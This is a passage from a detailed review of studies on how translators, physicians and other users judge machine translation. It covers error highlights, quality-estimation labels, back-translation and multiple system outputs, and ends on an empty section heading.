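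Translators liked seeing which parts of an earlier sentence matched the current one, and some found the origin of a word useful for difficult terms but distracting for basic vocabulary. They were least positive about explanations of how the machine translation was assembled. "Too much information becomes an obstacle", one said. Another thought the matches were worse in the version with explanations, although their quality was the same. Coppers and colleagues suspect that the low match percentages displayed on screen put that translator off. The researchers had deliberately not explained the new features, and some participants did not understand them or even notice a difference.

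Coppers and colleagues conclude that the extra information helped translators assess suggestions. Participants gave fewer neutral answers about whether the machine translation improved their work when they had it, and those who clicked on words in earlier translations were more likely to then use them. This suggests that participants chose more decisively, but the researchers did not check the finished translations for errors, so it is unclear whether the choices were better.

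The display could even encourage misplaced trust. In a scenario that Coppers and colleagues describe, a translator called Eva sees the same phrase in the machine translation and in two earlier translations, and quickly decides that it is correct. But Intellingo copies matching phrases from the translation memory into its machine translation, which partly explains why the two agree. A mistake that someone once confirmed could therefore seem to be supported independently by two sources.

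### Feeling in control and catching errors

Briva-Iglesias argues that translators preferred the interactive mode because they felt more in control. The questionnaire from the two-week study supports this only weakly. After each session, the translators rated the mode on pairs of adjectives such as "boring" and "exciting", and the researcher converted the answers to scores from −3 to +3. One group of pairs, including "unpredictable–predictable" and "obstructive–supportive", is meant to measure the sense of control.

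| What the adjectives measure | Post-editing | Interactive | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall appeal | 0.67 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Ease of understanding | 1.26 | 1.59 | Yes |
| Efficiency | 0.70 | 1.26 | Yes |
| Control and predictability | 1.04 | 1.29 | No |
| Stimulation | 0.42 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Novelty | 0.25 | 1.02 | Yes |

The difference in control was the smallest of the six. The study had only 11 participants and may have missed a real effect, but the translators seem to have preferred the interactive mode more because it was stimulating and new than because of the control it gave them. Their ratings of the experience did not correlate significantly with speed, fluency or adequacy in either mode.

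Whether people like a tool and feel in control of it doesn't show how many errors they catch. None of these interactive trials reported how many wrong suggestions remained in the finished text. The reviewers' changes in the CASMACAT trial are an imprecise measure of this because the reviewers corrected style as well as meaning. The adequacy ratings in the two-week study are a closer measure because they concern how much of the meaning each translation kept. One expert reviewer read all 120,102 translated words and gave average scores of 3.76 out of 4 for interactive work and 3.74 for post-editing, a difference that was not significant.

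Such averages can hide critical errors. Suppose a reversed obligation in a contract scores 1 and every other segment scores 4. Seven such errors in 1,000 segments would lower the average by only about 0.02, the entire difference between the two modes. Translators using one mode could therefore miss several more critical errors per thousand segments without the trial detecting it. Planting known errors in the suggestions would test this directly, as *QE4PE* did for post-editing.

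## Error highlights and suggested corrections: two studies with planted errors

Kay's proofreader had to check every pronoun because the program could not mark the wrong ones. Error highlights are meant to provide such marks. They save work only if most of them are right, and they are safe only if the translator still notices unmarked errors.

Two studies tested error highlights with professional post-editors. The researchers planted serious errors in the machine translations so they could count how many remained after editing. *QE4PE* used a neural translation system, and *Smarter edits?* (Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

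### How software decides which words to mark

Word-level quality estimation scores how likely each word of a translation is to be wrong. Related methods score whole sentences for readers who don't know the target language or agencies that want to skip some segments, but highlights are meant for someone who will read both the source and the translation.

One way to find likely errors is to use a model trained on translations in which people have marked the errors and graded their severity. Both studies used XCOMET, an open model of this kind. It reads the source and the translation together, estimates the probability that each word or part of a word is correct or belongs to a minor, major or critical error, and applies the most probable label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that XCOMET gives "take" in "You may take this medicine together with alcohol" a 55 percent chance of being correct,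 10 percent of being a minor error, 15 percent of being a major one and 20 percent of being a critical one. It labels the word correct and doesn't highlight it, although the chance of some kind of error is 45 percent.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, added the three error probabilities together so that a tool can set its own threshold. With a threshold of 40 percent, the tool would highlight "take". They found that XCOMET's default setting misses many errors. In an English–Italian test, a human editor had changed 51 to 60 percent of the words it marked (its precision), but it marked only 26 to 32 percent of all the words the editor changed (its recall). They warn that low recall could lead editors to overlook errors if they assume the highlights are complete.

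Another method relies on the translation system's own uncertainty and needs no human labels. A neural system gives each word a probability p, from which the software can calculate

surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 3.3 bits. *QE4PE* used a refinement called Monte Carlo dropout. The software runs the sentence through the network ten times, each time with a different random part switched off, and marks words whose probability varies a lot between runs. For instance, "medicine" might get probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91 in three of the runs, while "take" gets 0.60, 0.15 and 0.40.

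A large language model can also list the errors. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained one at Google to write out each error with its severity, its category and a few surrounding words to show where it is. The model was competitive with XCOMET.

Omissions are hard to highlight with any of these methods, because a tool can't colour a word that isn't there. In the medicine leaflet, it can at most mark a word next to the missing "not", such as "take". The translator then has to work out why a word that looks fine is marked.

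### QE4PE: 24 translators and 13 planted errors

*QE4PE* involved 42 professional translators. Twenty-four did the main editing task, half from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Six others supplied edits for the human-made highlights, and 12 judged the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB, an open neural system with 3.3 billion parameters. The researchers planted 13 critical errors in each language, for example by reversing statements, swapping numbers and corrupting acronyms. In one Dutch abstract, "no significant differences" became "significant differences".

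Each of four conditions had three translators per language. One group saw no highlights, and the other three each saw one kind, based on XCOMET, the translation system's uncertainty, or human edits. For the human highlights, three translators had edited the same texts earlier, and the researchers marked whatever at least two of them had changed. The researchers measured everyone's speed in a warm-up task so that they could give each condition a fast, an average and a slow translator in each language.

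Highlights did not consistently make translators faster, even when people had made the highlights. Translators who were fast or slow to begin with stayed that way, whatever they saw. The researchers also compared translators' speed with their speed on later work without highlights. Of those who had seen highlights, two thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, but two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suggest that translators stop to check a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a highlighted slip in style.

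The effect on errors depends on which errors one counts. The last two rows of the table come from a random sample of 148 segments in which the judges marked every error they found. The raw machine translations of these segments had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

| | No highlights | Human-made | XCOMET | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors marked | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
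| Planted errors edited | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left per translator, Italian | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left per translator, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Translators edited 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors when they had highlights. In each condition, six translators had 13 errors each, for a total of 78. They edited 34 without highlights and 47 to 49 with them. The uncertainty method marked every planted error in both languages, but translators still left 40 percent of them unedited. Highlights made no visible difference for the removed negation, the error most like the one in the medicine leaflet. XCOMET marked it in both languages, but three of the six translators who saw XCOMET's highlights edited it, the same number as among the six who saw no highlights.

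The texts also contained errors that the machine translation had made by itself. Across the two languages, translators with either kind of automatic highlight left more of the major ones than translators without highlights. Each figure comes from only three people, so one careless or careful translator could change the result, and this doesn't show that highlights do harm. But the gain on planted errors may not extend to these ordinary errors.

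Planted errors are probably easier to detect than the system's own errors, especially for the uncertainty method. Suppose NLLB translates the leaflet correctly and a researcher deletes the "not". NLLB gave "not" a high probability at that point, so it might give "take" a probability of only 0.02, a surprisal of 5.6 bits. If NLLB omits the "not" itself, it must have given "take" a fairly high probability there, perhaps 0.55, or 0.9 bits. These figures are invented, but the results fit this explanation. The uncertainty highlights covered all the planted errors, but only 31 to 37 percent of the text that translators without highlights chose to change.

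### Do highlights find errors or provoke edits?

The Italian translators who saw the human-made highlights edited 37 percent of the highlighted text. Either the highlights marked real problems, or the translators felt they ought to change anything highlighted.

To separate these explanations, the researchers overlaid the same highlights on the work of the three Italian translators who had worked without highlights. Those translators had changed 18 percent of the marked text. For comparison, the researchers repeated the measurement with randomly placed marks.

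| Italian | Marked text edited | Other text edited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made highlights, shown | 37% | 8% | 4.6 |
| Human-made highlights, projected | 18% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Random marks, projected | 6% | 5% | 1.2 |

In a text of 1,000 characters, the human-made highlights covered about 150. Translators who saw the highlights edited about 56 of those 150 characters, and translators who didn't see them edited 27. By subtraction, the highlights led to about half of the first group's edits to those characters.

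But the translators who saw highlights also edited more of the text that had none, about 68 of the remaining 850 characters, compared with 26 for those who didn't see them. Perhaps the highlights made them more alert in general, or they were people who edit more anyway. The ratio in the last column allows for this difference. Translators who could not see the highlights were still six times as likely to edit the marked text as the rest of the text, so the highlights did point to real problems.

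Highlights can prompt useful edits. The Italian translators with human-made highlights left 6 major errors, compared with 19 for those without highlights, so many of their extra edits were probably improvements. Those with XCOMET highlights edited more of the text than those with human-made highlights (16 percent compared with 12 percent) but left 28 major errors.

The Dutch results were different. Translators edited 26 percent of the text under the human-made highlights when they saw them, and 28 percent when they didn't. In the rest of the text, editing fell from 11 percent without highlights to 6 percent with them. The Dutch translators seem to have concentrated on the marked words at the expense of the others. The researchers suggest that cultural factors may explain the contrast with the Italians. Differences in habit between a few individuals are a simpler explanation, although the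 researchers say the pattern was consistent within each language.

### Adding a correction to click

With only a highlight, translators have to work out for themselves what is wrong. Van Tellingen and colleagues tested whether they do better when the software also suggests a correction. Eight freelance translators, most with more than ten years' experience, edited eight Dutch translations of English news and biomedical texts, each about 200 words long. Every translator edited two texts in each of four conditions. This avoids a weakness of *QE4PE*, in which different people worked in different conditions.

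In one condition the translators post-edited without help, and in another they saw XCOMET's highlights. For the other two conditions, the researchers had the language model xTower write a corrected version of each translation, and the software highlighted every place where the two versions differed. One of these conditions showed only the highlights, while the other also showed xTower's wording in a small box that the translator could click to insert it.

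The researchers planted two critical errors in each text, 16 in all.

| | Plain post-editing | XCOMET highlights | xTower highlights | xTower highlights and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Number fixed, as published | 80 | 125 | 125 | 121 |
| Number that fits the percentage | 20 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The paper's counts do not match its percentages. It gives the number of errors fixed out of 128, but 125 out of 128 is 98 percent, not 90.6. Eight translators with 16 errors each had 128 chances to fix an error, but these were spread over four conditions, which leaves 32 per condition. Out of 32, the percentages correspond to whole numbers, shown in the last row. They also fit the paper's report that translators fixed 79 percent of the planted errors in news and 83 percent in biomedical texts. The paper also states that translators missed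 seven errors when they had corrections, but a rate of 84.4 percent means they missed five. The percentages are therefore more believable than the counts, but van Tellingen and colleagues would have to confirm them.

On this reading, highlights reduced the number of missed errors from 12 to 3. Clickable corrections appear to do worse, but the difference is two errors and could easily be due to chance.

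These results are a best case, because the researchers added missing highlights by hand. XCOMET had marked only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and xTower had changed only 10. The researchers wanted to know whether a highlight helps a translator spot an error, and the study answers that question well. It doesn't show how many errors translators would catch with the highlights that the software produces on its own.

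Neither highlights nor corrections significantly affected speed or overall quality, as rated by an experienced translator. Individuals differed greatly, and with eight participants the study could have missed a modest gain. The translators accepted 49 percent of the corrections on average, with individual rates from 27 to 77 percent. Many of the rejected corrections were valid alternative wordings.

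### What the translators noticed

In both studies, translators' opinions of the highlights did not match the errors they caught. Most translators in *QE4PE* said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". The translators with human-made highlights were hardly more positive. In the second study, five of the eight thought highlights had made no difference to the errors they spotted, although the group had missed four times as many errors without highlights.

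Translators, by contrast, overrated the clickable corrections. Seven said the corrections had helped them find errors, and six thought they had worked faster, but they fixed no more planted errors than with highlights alone and were no faster on average. They also rated xTower's highlights as more accurate than XCOMET's, without knowing which was which, although XCOMET's were more accurate when measured against the changes translators made without help. XCOMET sometimes marked a single letter or part of a word, which may have made its highlights look arbitrary.

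Translators can't directly observe the benefit of a highlight. Someone who corrects a highlighted number can't tell whether they would have noticed it anyway, and nobody told the translators without highlights what they had missed. False alarms, however, are obvious and interrupt the work. Three of the eight translators in the second study thought highlights had slowed them down, mainly because they had to deal with the wrong ones. When a correction came with the highlight, they tended to treat a false alarm as an optional rewording, which was less annoying.

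A favourable opinion is therefore weak evidence that a tool makes translation safer. In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested an interface for marking and correcting errors on 12 volunteers. The average rating for mental demand was 4.2 without automatic highlights, 2.9 with highlights from XCOMET, and 2.7 with highlights and explanations from the language model GPT-4o. But each person worked on only two sentences per condition, and the researchers did not report how many errors the volunteers caught, so the lower ratings could mean either that the highlights helped or that people checked less.

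### Stronger detectors and better translations

NLLB, xTower and XCOMET are modest open models, and much stronger ones are now available. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues still found a significant gap between software and people in detecting errors, with large differences between languages. A year later, the gap had closed for at least one language pair. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations, many of them by large language models, and tested how well various detectors matched the linguists' marks.

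| Detector | Severe errors found | Marks that matched an expert's | Cost per 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 33.5% | 36.4% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 46.2% | $85 |
| Three language models combined | 82.0% | 45.8% | $1,720 |
| Another human expert | 65.3% | 44.3% | $48,920 |

GPT-5.4 found more than twice as many severe errors as XCOMET, and more than a second human expert, for less than one cent per segment. A tool could therefore mark many errors that went unmarked in the two trials. The hand-made highlights of van Tellingen and colleagues are a reasonable guide to how translators might use a detector that marks nearly every serious error.

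There is less reason to expect post-editors to work faster. In a 2021 study that van Tellingen and colleagues cite, Raksha Shenoy and colleagues argued that highlights would help post-editors only once detectors reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 49 percent in the Russian test and the three combined models scored 52, but the human experts scored only 46 against one another. If experts disagree this much about what counts as an error, 80 percent may be out of reach for any detector. *QE4PE* found no consistent gain in speed even with human-made highlights, so detector accuracy is probably not the only obstacle.

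More than half of GPT-5.4's marks matched nothing the expert had marked, so translators would still see many highlights they disagree with. The test was also lenient, because it counted two marks as a match if they shared even a single character. The language models tended to mark longer stretches than the experts, which would give translators more text to examine.

A tool that showed only the marks the model rates as more serious would miss some severe errors, because models often underrate them. GPT-5.4's marks covered 74.7 percent of severe errors in total, but those it rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale covered only 61.3 percent. The human experts underrated severe errors in much the same way.

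Better translations also make a larger share of the highlights false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector marks 80 percent of wrong words and 2 percent of correct ones. In a 1,000-word text with 50 wrong words, it marks 40 of them and 19 correct words, so about two thirds of the highlights are right. If a better translation system gets only 5 words wrong, the same detector marks 4 of them and about 20 correct words, so about one highlight in six is right. A translator who has dismissed five false alarms in a row may dismiss the sixth highlight too, even if it marks a real error.

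Results for Russian may not hold for other languages. In tests on translations from English into Italian and Chinese, only about 11 percent of GPT-5.4's marks matched a human annotator's. Annotators had marked far fewer errors in those texts, which lowers any detector's score, but GPT-5.4 also found a smaller share of the severe errors in Chinese (59 percent).

### Errors that no highlight marks

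A translator who learns to rely on highlights may stop checking the rest of the text and so make errors of omission. Whether highlights make translation safer overall depends on three quantities:

share of errors caught = r × m + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the share of errors the software marks, m is the share of marked errors the translator fixes, and u is the share of unmarked errors the translator fixes.

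In the second study, translators fixed 62.5 percent of errors without help and 90.6 percent when every error was marked. XCOMET's own highlights would have marked 11 of the 16 errors (r = 69 percent). If the translators had checked the unmarked text as carefully as they did without help, they would have fixed 0.69 × 90.6 + 0.31 × 62.5, or about 82 percent of errors. Even if they had missed every unmarked error, they would have fixed about 62 percent, nearly the same as without highlights.

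The calculation looks worse for ordinary errors, which are harder to detect. In the Russian test, XCOMET marked only 33.5 percent of the severe ones. At that rate, translators would have to catch at least 48 percent of the unmarked errors to do as well as they did without highlights. At GPT-5.4's rate of 74.7 percent, they would do better than without highlights even if they never looked at the unmarked text. These estimates combine results from different languages and texts, and assume that translators would keep fixing nine out of ten marked errors, which is doubtful if most highlights are false alarms. In *QE4PE*, translators edited only 60 percent of the planted errors when the software had marked them all.

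Highlights can also change which errors get through, even when the total stays the same. Without them, translators overlook different errors, so a second reader may catch what the first missed. If both rely on the same software, both are likely to miss the errors it doesn't mark.

*QE4PE* offers a little direct evidence that highlights can lead translators to overlook unmarked errors. One planted error added something that was not in the source, and XCOMET did not mark it in either language. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six who saw XCOMET's highlights did. With so few people, the difference could be chance, and one of six translators without highlights corrected a corrupted acronym that XCOMET also missed, compared with two of six with highlights. The drop in editing outside the highlights among the Dutch translators points to the same risk. After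 finding errors that the software had missed, some participants instead began "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". This is safer, but it makes the highlights of little use.

Neither trial can settle whether highlighting some errors changes how often translators fix the unmarked ones. The second trial marked every planted error, and *QE4PE* did not vary which errors were marked. A direct test would highlight a random half of the planted errors and compare how often translators fix the other half with how often they fix those same errors when nothing is highlighted.

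A tool could also reduce the risk by showing highlights only after the translator has finished a first check. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review error marks made earlier by themselves, by someone else or by software. The revised marks were better, mostly because the reviewers found errors that the first pass had missed. So people can find errors that aren't already marked, at least when finding errors is their whole task.

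Popov and colleagues tried both orders with reports from the three combined language models. Experts who first worked alone marked 5.6 errors per segment, and raised this to 7.0 after seeing the report. A different group, who had the report from the start, marked 6.0. The researchers did not check whether the added marks were correct. Most of the additions were minor, since the average number of major errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11 per segment. A second pass also takes time, and translators paid by the word may not want to do one.

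## Choosing a translation one cannot read: physicians and other users

The post-editors who saw error highlights could compare each marked word with the source text, but many other people who use machine translation know only one of the two languages. Some, such as a doctor writing instructions for a patient, know what the text should say but can't read the translation. Others can't read the source, so they can tell whether the translation is fluent and plausible but not whether it is faithful.

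Both groups can accept or reject a translation, but they have little basis for the decision. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 452 people in a public museum. Those who did not know both languages often relied too much on machine translation because they could not evaluate it and had no alternative.

### What a back-translation can show

Writers can check a translation by having the software translate it back into their own language, which takes one click in many apps. Suppose a German pharmacist who reads no English checks the English version of a medicine leaflet this way. The software translates "You may take this medicine together with alcohol" back as "Sie dürfen dieses Arzneimittel zusammen mit Alkohol einnehmen". The pharmacist compares this with the original German and sees that "nicht" ("not") is missing.

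A back-translation involves two translations, and either can be wrong. If only the second is wrong, the writer gets a false alarm about the first. In one hospital note written in English, a patient had lost consciousness after staff placed an intravenous line. Translated into Chinese and back, the note became "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the odd present tense may come entirely from the translation back into English.

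The back-translation can also hide an error. Doctors call a temporary course of a drug a "bridge". If the software chose the Chinese word for a bridge over a river, the back-translation would probably contain "bridge" again, and the English-speaking doctor would see nothing wrong.

For these reasons, researchers have long advised against the practice. It also helps only the writer, since a reader who doesn't know the source language can't use a translation back into it.

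### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with quality estimation in a study of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Google Translate, by then a neural system, translated into Chinese 28 English sentences from six sets of discharge instructions given to emergency patients. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the Chinese version to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

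The researchers asked them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal questions. In practice, the law may require a qualified person to review such translations.

Everyone first judged all the sentences without help, then judged them again, 35 with a back-translation and 30 with a label from quality estimation software. The label described the translation as consistent with the source, as keeping most of the meaning, or as keeping only some of the meaning and missing significant parts.

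Three bilingual physicians provided the correct answers. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as posing at least a moderate clinical risk. The one life-threatening translation garbled a diagnosis of epilepsy and ran the name of a drug together with the word "bridge".

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence:

score = average of (± confidence ÷ 5)

The score is positive for a correct decision and negative for a wrong one. A physician who is wrong with full confidence scores −1 on that sentence, while one who is wrong but very unsure scores only −0.2. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations. The formula gives values between −1 and 1, so these published figures are probably in hundredths. They are not percentages of correct decisions, and the score can also rise because people become more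 confident in decisions they were already getting right.

The result was very different for dangerous translations. For six of the nine riskier sentences, the table shows the share of physicians who correctly withheld the Chinese version.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
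| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A painkiller, with a warning not to drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

On average, physicians with back-translations withheld 87 percent of these translations, while those with quality labels withheld 46 percent. The third sentence resembles the warning in the medicine leaflet. More than half of the physicians with quality labels would have given the patient the faulty version.

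The labels were often wrong, but physicians could have used them more safely. The software labeled two of the nine risky translations consistent with the source, five mostly right and two seriously incomplete. A physician who gave patients only the "consistent" translations would have withheld seven of the nine and made the right decision on 19 of the 28 sentences overall. Many physicians evidently accepted the middle label as good enough. Both high-risk translations had that label, and 63 percent of the group would have given patients the one about the knee. The labels might have worked better if they had recommended an action, such as having a bilingual colleague check the sentence, instead of describing how much of the meaning was preserved.

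Physicians who used back-translation scored lower than the other group on the adequate translations, a drawback that the table doesn't show. They probably withheld more good ones. Withholding everything would have caught every error, but it would have been the wrong decision for 15 of the 28 sentences. Withholding a translation also leaves the patient with nothing to read at home, and patients often forget what an interpreter has told them.

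False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, because Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. About a third of the translations in their experiment were risky. In a 2019 study that they cite, Google Translate's errors could have caused clinically significant harm in 8 percent of sentences in Chinese and 2 percent in Spanish. Suppose physicians checked 100 typical Chinese sentences, caught seven of the eight harmful ones, and also rejected 30 percent (an invented figure) of the 92 harmless ones. They would withhold about 28 harmless sentences to stop seven harmful ones. Newer systems probably make fewer errors, so an even larger share of the rejected sentences would be harmless.

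Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the quality label, which could reassure physicians about good translations, with the back-translation, which could expose dangerous ones. They did not test the combination, and physicians would still have to decide what to do when the two conflicted.

### Four kinds of feedback compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four kinds of feedback on 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. The participants imagined that they wanted to pass on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they decided whether the Spanish was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review, first without feedback and then with it. According to bilingual annotators, half were safe to share. Each participant saw only one kind of feedback:

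- error highlights from XCOMET, on the Spanish words
- a short assessment in English, written by the language model Llama 3
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of questions and answers.

To make the table, Llama 3 wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the leaflet, one question might be "May the patient take this medicine with alcohol?" The answer would be "No" from the original and "Yes" from the back-translation of the faulty version. The table showed matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue.

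| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 3.83 |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.39 |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.39 |

All the aids except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The question table did significantly better than highlights or the written assessment, but its lead over plain back-translation could be due to chance. Highlights had helped professional post-editors find planted errors, but here they marked words that the participants couldn't read. Participants could see from a red Spanish word that something might be wrong, but couldn't tell whether the mistake was harmless.

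The written assessments were as popular as the question table but led more people to abandon a correct decision. Users had no easy way to check an assessment, whereas with the other two aids they compared two pieces of English and drew their own conclusions. One participant who had the question table wrote, "if the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again". A more recent model might write more reliable assessments, but users who can't check them would still have to take them on trust.

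Part of the difference between the groups existed before they saw any feedback. The group that would get the question table started with a higher confidence-weighted score than the group that would get highlights (0.28 against 0.16). The table group still gained more, rising to 0.49, while the highlights group rose to 0.24.

The question table also has the weaknesses of the back-translation it relies on. If the back-translation hides an error, the two answers match. The table averaged fewer than three questions per sentence, so it could also miss a detail that no question covered.

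Ki and colleagues planted the errors in otherwise good Spanish translations written by humans. A translation system's own errors might be harder to spot. Even so, participants were generally better at recognising translations that were safe to share than those that were not. Physicians using back-translations showed the opposite pattern. The language may explain the difference. Good Spanish usually back-translates into natural English, which reassures the reader, while even good Chinese may back-translate into English that sounds odd. People may therefore judge the translation by how smooth the back-translation is.

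### More confidence, same quality

Writers who suspect a problem can also reword the original and translate it again. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. In the study, 52 English speakers typed requests for web forms, such as a hotel booking, while neural systems translated them into Czech or Estonian, which the participants didn't know. Depending on the task, the screen also showed a back-translation, highlights on English words that might have caused errors, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or none.

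Back-translation raised people's confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly improve the translations, as rated by native speakers of Czech and Estonian. In general, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Participants were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that produced better translations.

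Rewording the English sometimes improved the translation. "I teach my son English" came out in Czech as teaching him an Englishman, and one participant fixed this by changing "English" to "English language". But when another participant changed "has expired" to "is out of date", the Czech became ungrammatical and old-fashioned.

Zouhar and colleagues also compared the final requests with earlier complete versions. When people had only a back-translation, the match between the translation and the English they had typed improved by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but the English moved 0.24 points away from the message they had been asked to send. The translation ended up only 0.10 points closer to the intended message, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants seem to have found wording that the software handled well but that strayed from what they were supposed to say. However,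 the raters may have been too strict and treated harmless rewording as a change of meaning.

In the physician study, by contrast, physicians who had seen back-translations reported low confidence. They rated how confident they would be using Google Translate in their clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, while the other group gave the quality estimation system 2.6. The physicians had seen many bad translations of medical text, whereas most of the web-form requests were translated well. Back-translation can therefore raise or lower trust depending on the text, and it did not reliably help people tell good translations from bad overall in either study.

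### Two translations instead of one

Readers who don't know the source language can get a second translation from another system. In *Two is Better Than One*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2015) gave people working together across languages two machine translations instead of one. Statistical systems were still dominant at the time. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) reports that this study and a related one from 2014 found that a second translation improved performance and confidence without adding mental effort.

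Martindale and Carpuat tested the idea with neural systems and 26 American intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian. The analysts' usual work included scanning machine translations to decide which documents a human translator should see. In the test, they read translated online comments and marked those that expressed opinions on the war in Ukraine or on Hezbollah and ISIS. Twelve analysts saw translations from one neural system, and 14 saw translations from two. For half the tasks, each analyst also saw a literal translation from an older, rule-based system, which showed alternatives for ambiguous words, such as "who/when".

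A second neural translation more than doubled the odds of correctly judging whether a comment was relevant. An analyst who would be right 75 percent of the time with one translation would be right about 87 percent of the time with a second neural translation, about 82 percent with a literal translation added instead, and about 84 percent with both added, so a third version brought no further benefit. The literal translation did help analysts identify whom a comment was about. Neither addition significantly improved their judgement of whether a comment was favourable or hostile, which depends more on exact meaning.

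The second translation also made the analysts more confident, but their confidence remained a good guide to whether they were right.

This test favoured the second translation because the researchers chose material so that every task had at least two comments where the first system was misleading and the second was good enough to give the gist. Such cases may be less common in ordinary text.

### When all the candidates are wrong

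If one system translates the leaflet's warning about alcohol as "you may take" and another as "you may not take", at least one translation is wrong. The reader can't tell which, but knows to check that warning and can ask someone about it or avoid alcohol in the meantime. Differences in wording, such as "medicine" and "drug", are usually harmless, so the reader has to look for conflicts in meaning.

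Agreement is reassuring only if the systems tend to make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each mistranslate 10 sentences in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one sentence. Comparing them exposes nine of the first system's ten errors, and at most one of the 82 matching pairs is wrong. Now suppose that some sentences are hard for both systems, so they make the same mistake in six sentences, while each system's other four errors fall on different sentences. Comparing them exposes only four of the first system's errors, and six of the 92 matching pairs are wrong.

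Systems can share an error because they were trained on similar data, or because the source is ambiguous and they all produce the more common meaning. If the source itself contains a mistake, such as a wrong dose, every accurate translation will repeat it. Martindale and Carpuat used systems trained on substantially different data because invented content often stems from the training text. They suggest that a single large language model could instead supply several versions. That would be convenient, but if the model misinterprets a sentence, the same error may appear in every version.

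### Translating from an unknown language

Seeing more candidates helps little if none of them is right. In *Enabling Monolingual Translators* (2010), Koehn asked ten students at the University of Edinburgh to translate news stories from Arabic and Chinese, neither of which they knew. For half the stories, they post-edited the output of a statistical system. For the other half, they had a table of translation options like the one in Caitra, together with suggestions for completing the sentence.

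Judges compared each sentence with a professional reference translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning.

| | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Students, post-editing | 35% | 26% |
| Students, options and completions | 34% | 30% |
| Professional translators | 61% | 66% |

The options made no difference for Arabic, and the four-point gain for Chinese is within the margin of error. For Chinese, though, the results differed greatly by sentence length. Students got 33 percent of sentences of more than 30 words right with options, compared with 17 percent with post-editing, but only 21 percent of sentences of up to 15 words, compared with 48 percent with post-editing. Perhaps the options helped them make sense of long, muddled sentences but led them to change short ones that were already correct. The students did not translate the same stories in both conditions,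 so differences in the texts or the people could also have contributed.

Knowledge of the subject often made up for bad output. One Chinese sentence said that a match against Colombia would probably be the last appearance of the American team and its goalkeeper, Keller, in the tournament. The machine translation was a jumble of words about Colombia, the United States and a final performance. One student got the meaning right, while another wrote that both teams were likely to end up in the final. Both students' translations were coherent English, so a reader could not have told from the wording which was right.

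Names were harder. The system rendered Johndroe, an American name written in Chinese characters, as "Strong zhuo". The correct name was not among the options, and students wrote "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo".

Koehn concludes that a skilled writer who understands the subject may do as well as a professional translator. The best student got half the sentences right in both languages, and three students matched the weakest of the professionals on Arabic. But each person translated few sentences, and the professionals' scores were low partly because the judges were harsh. The students also could not confirm which of their sentences were correct, so a publisher would still need someone who knew the source language to check all of them.

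### Labelling, editing or asking for a new translation

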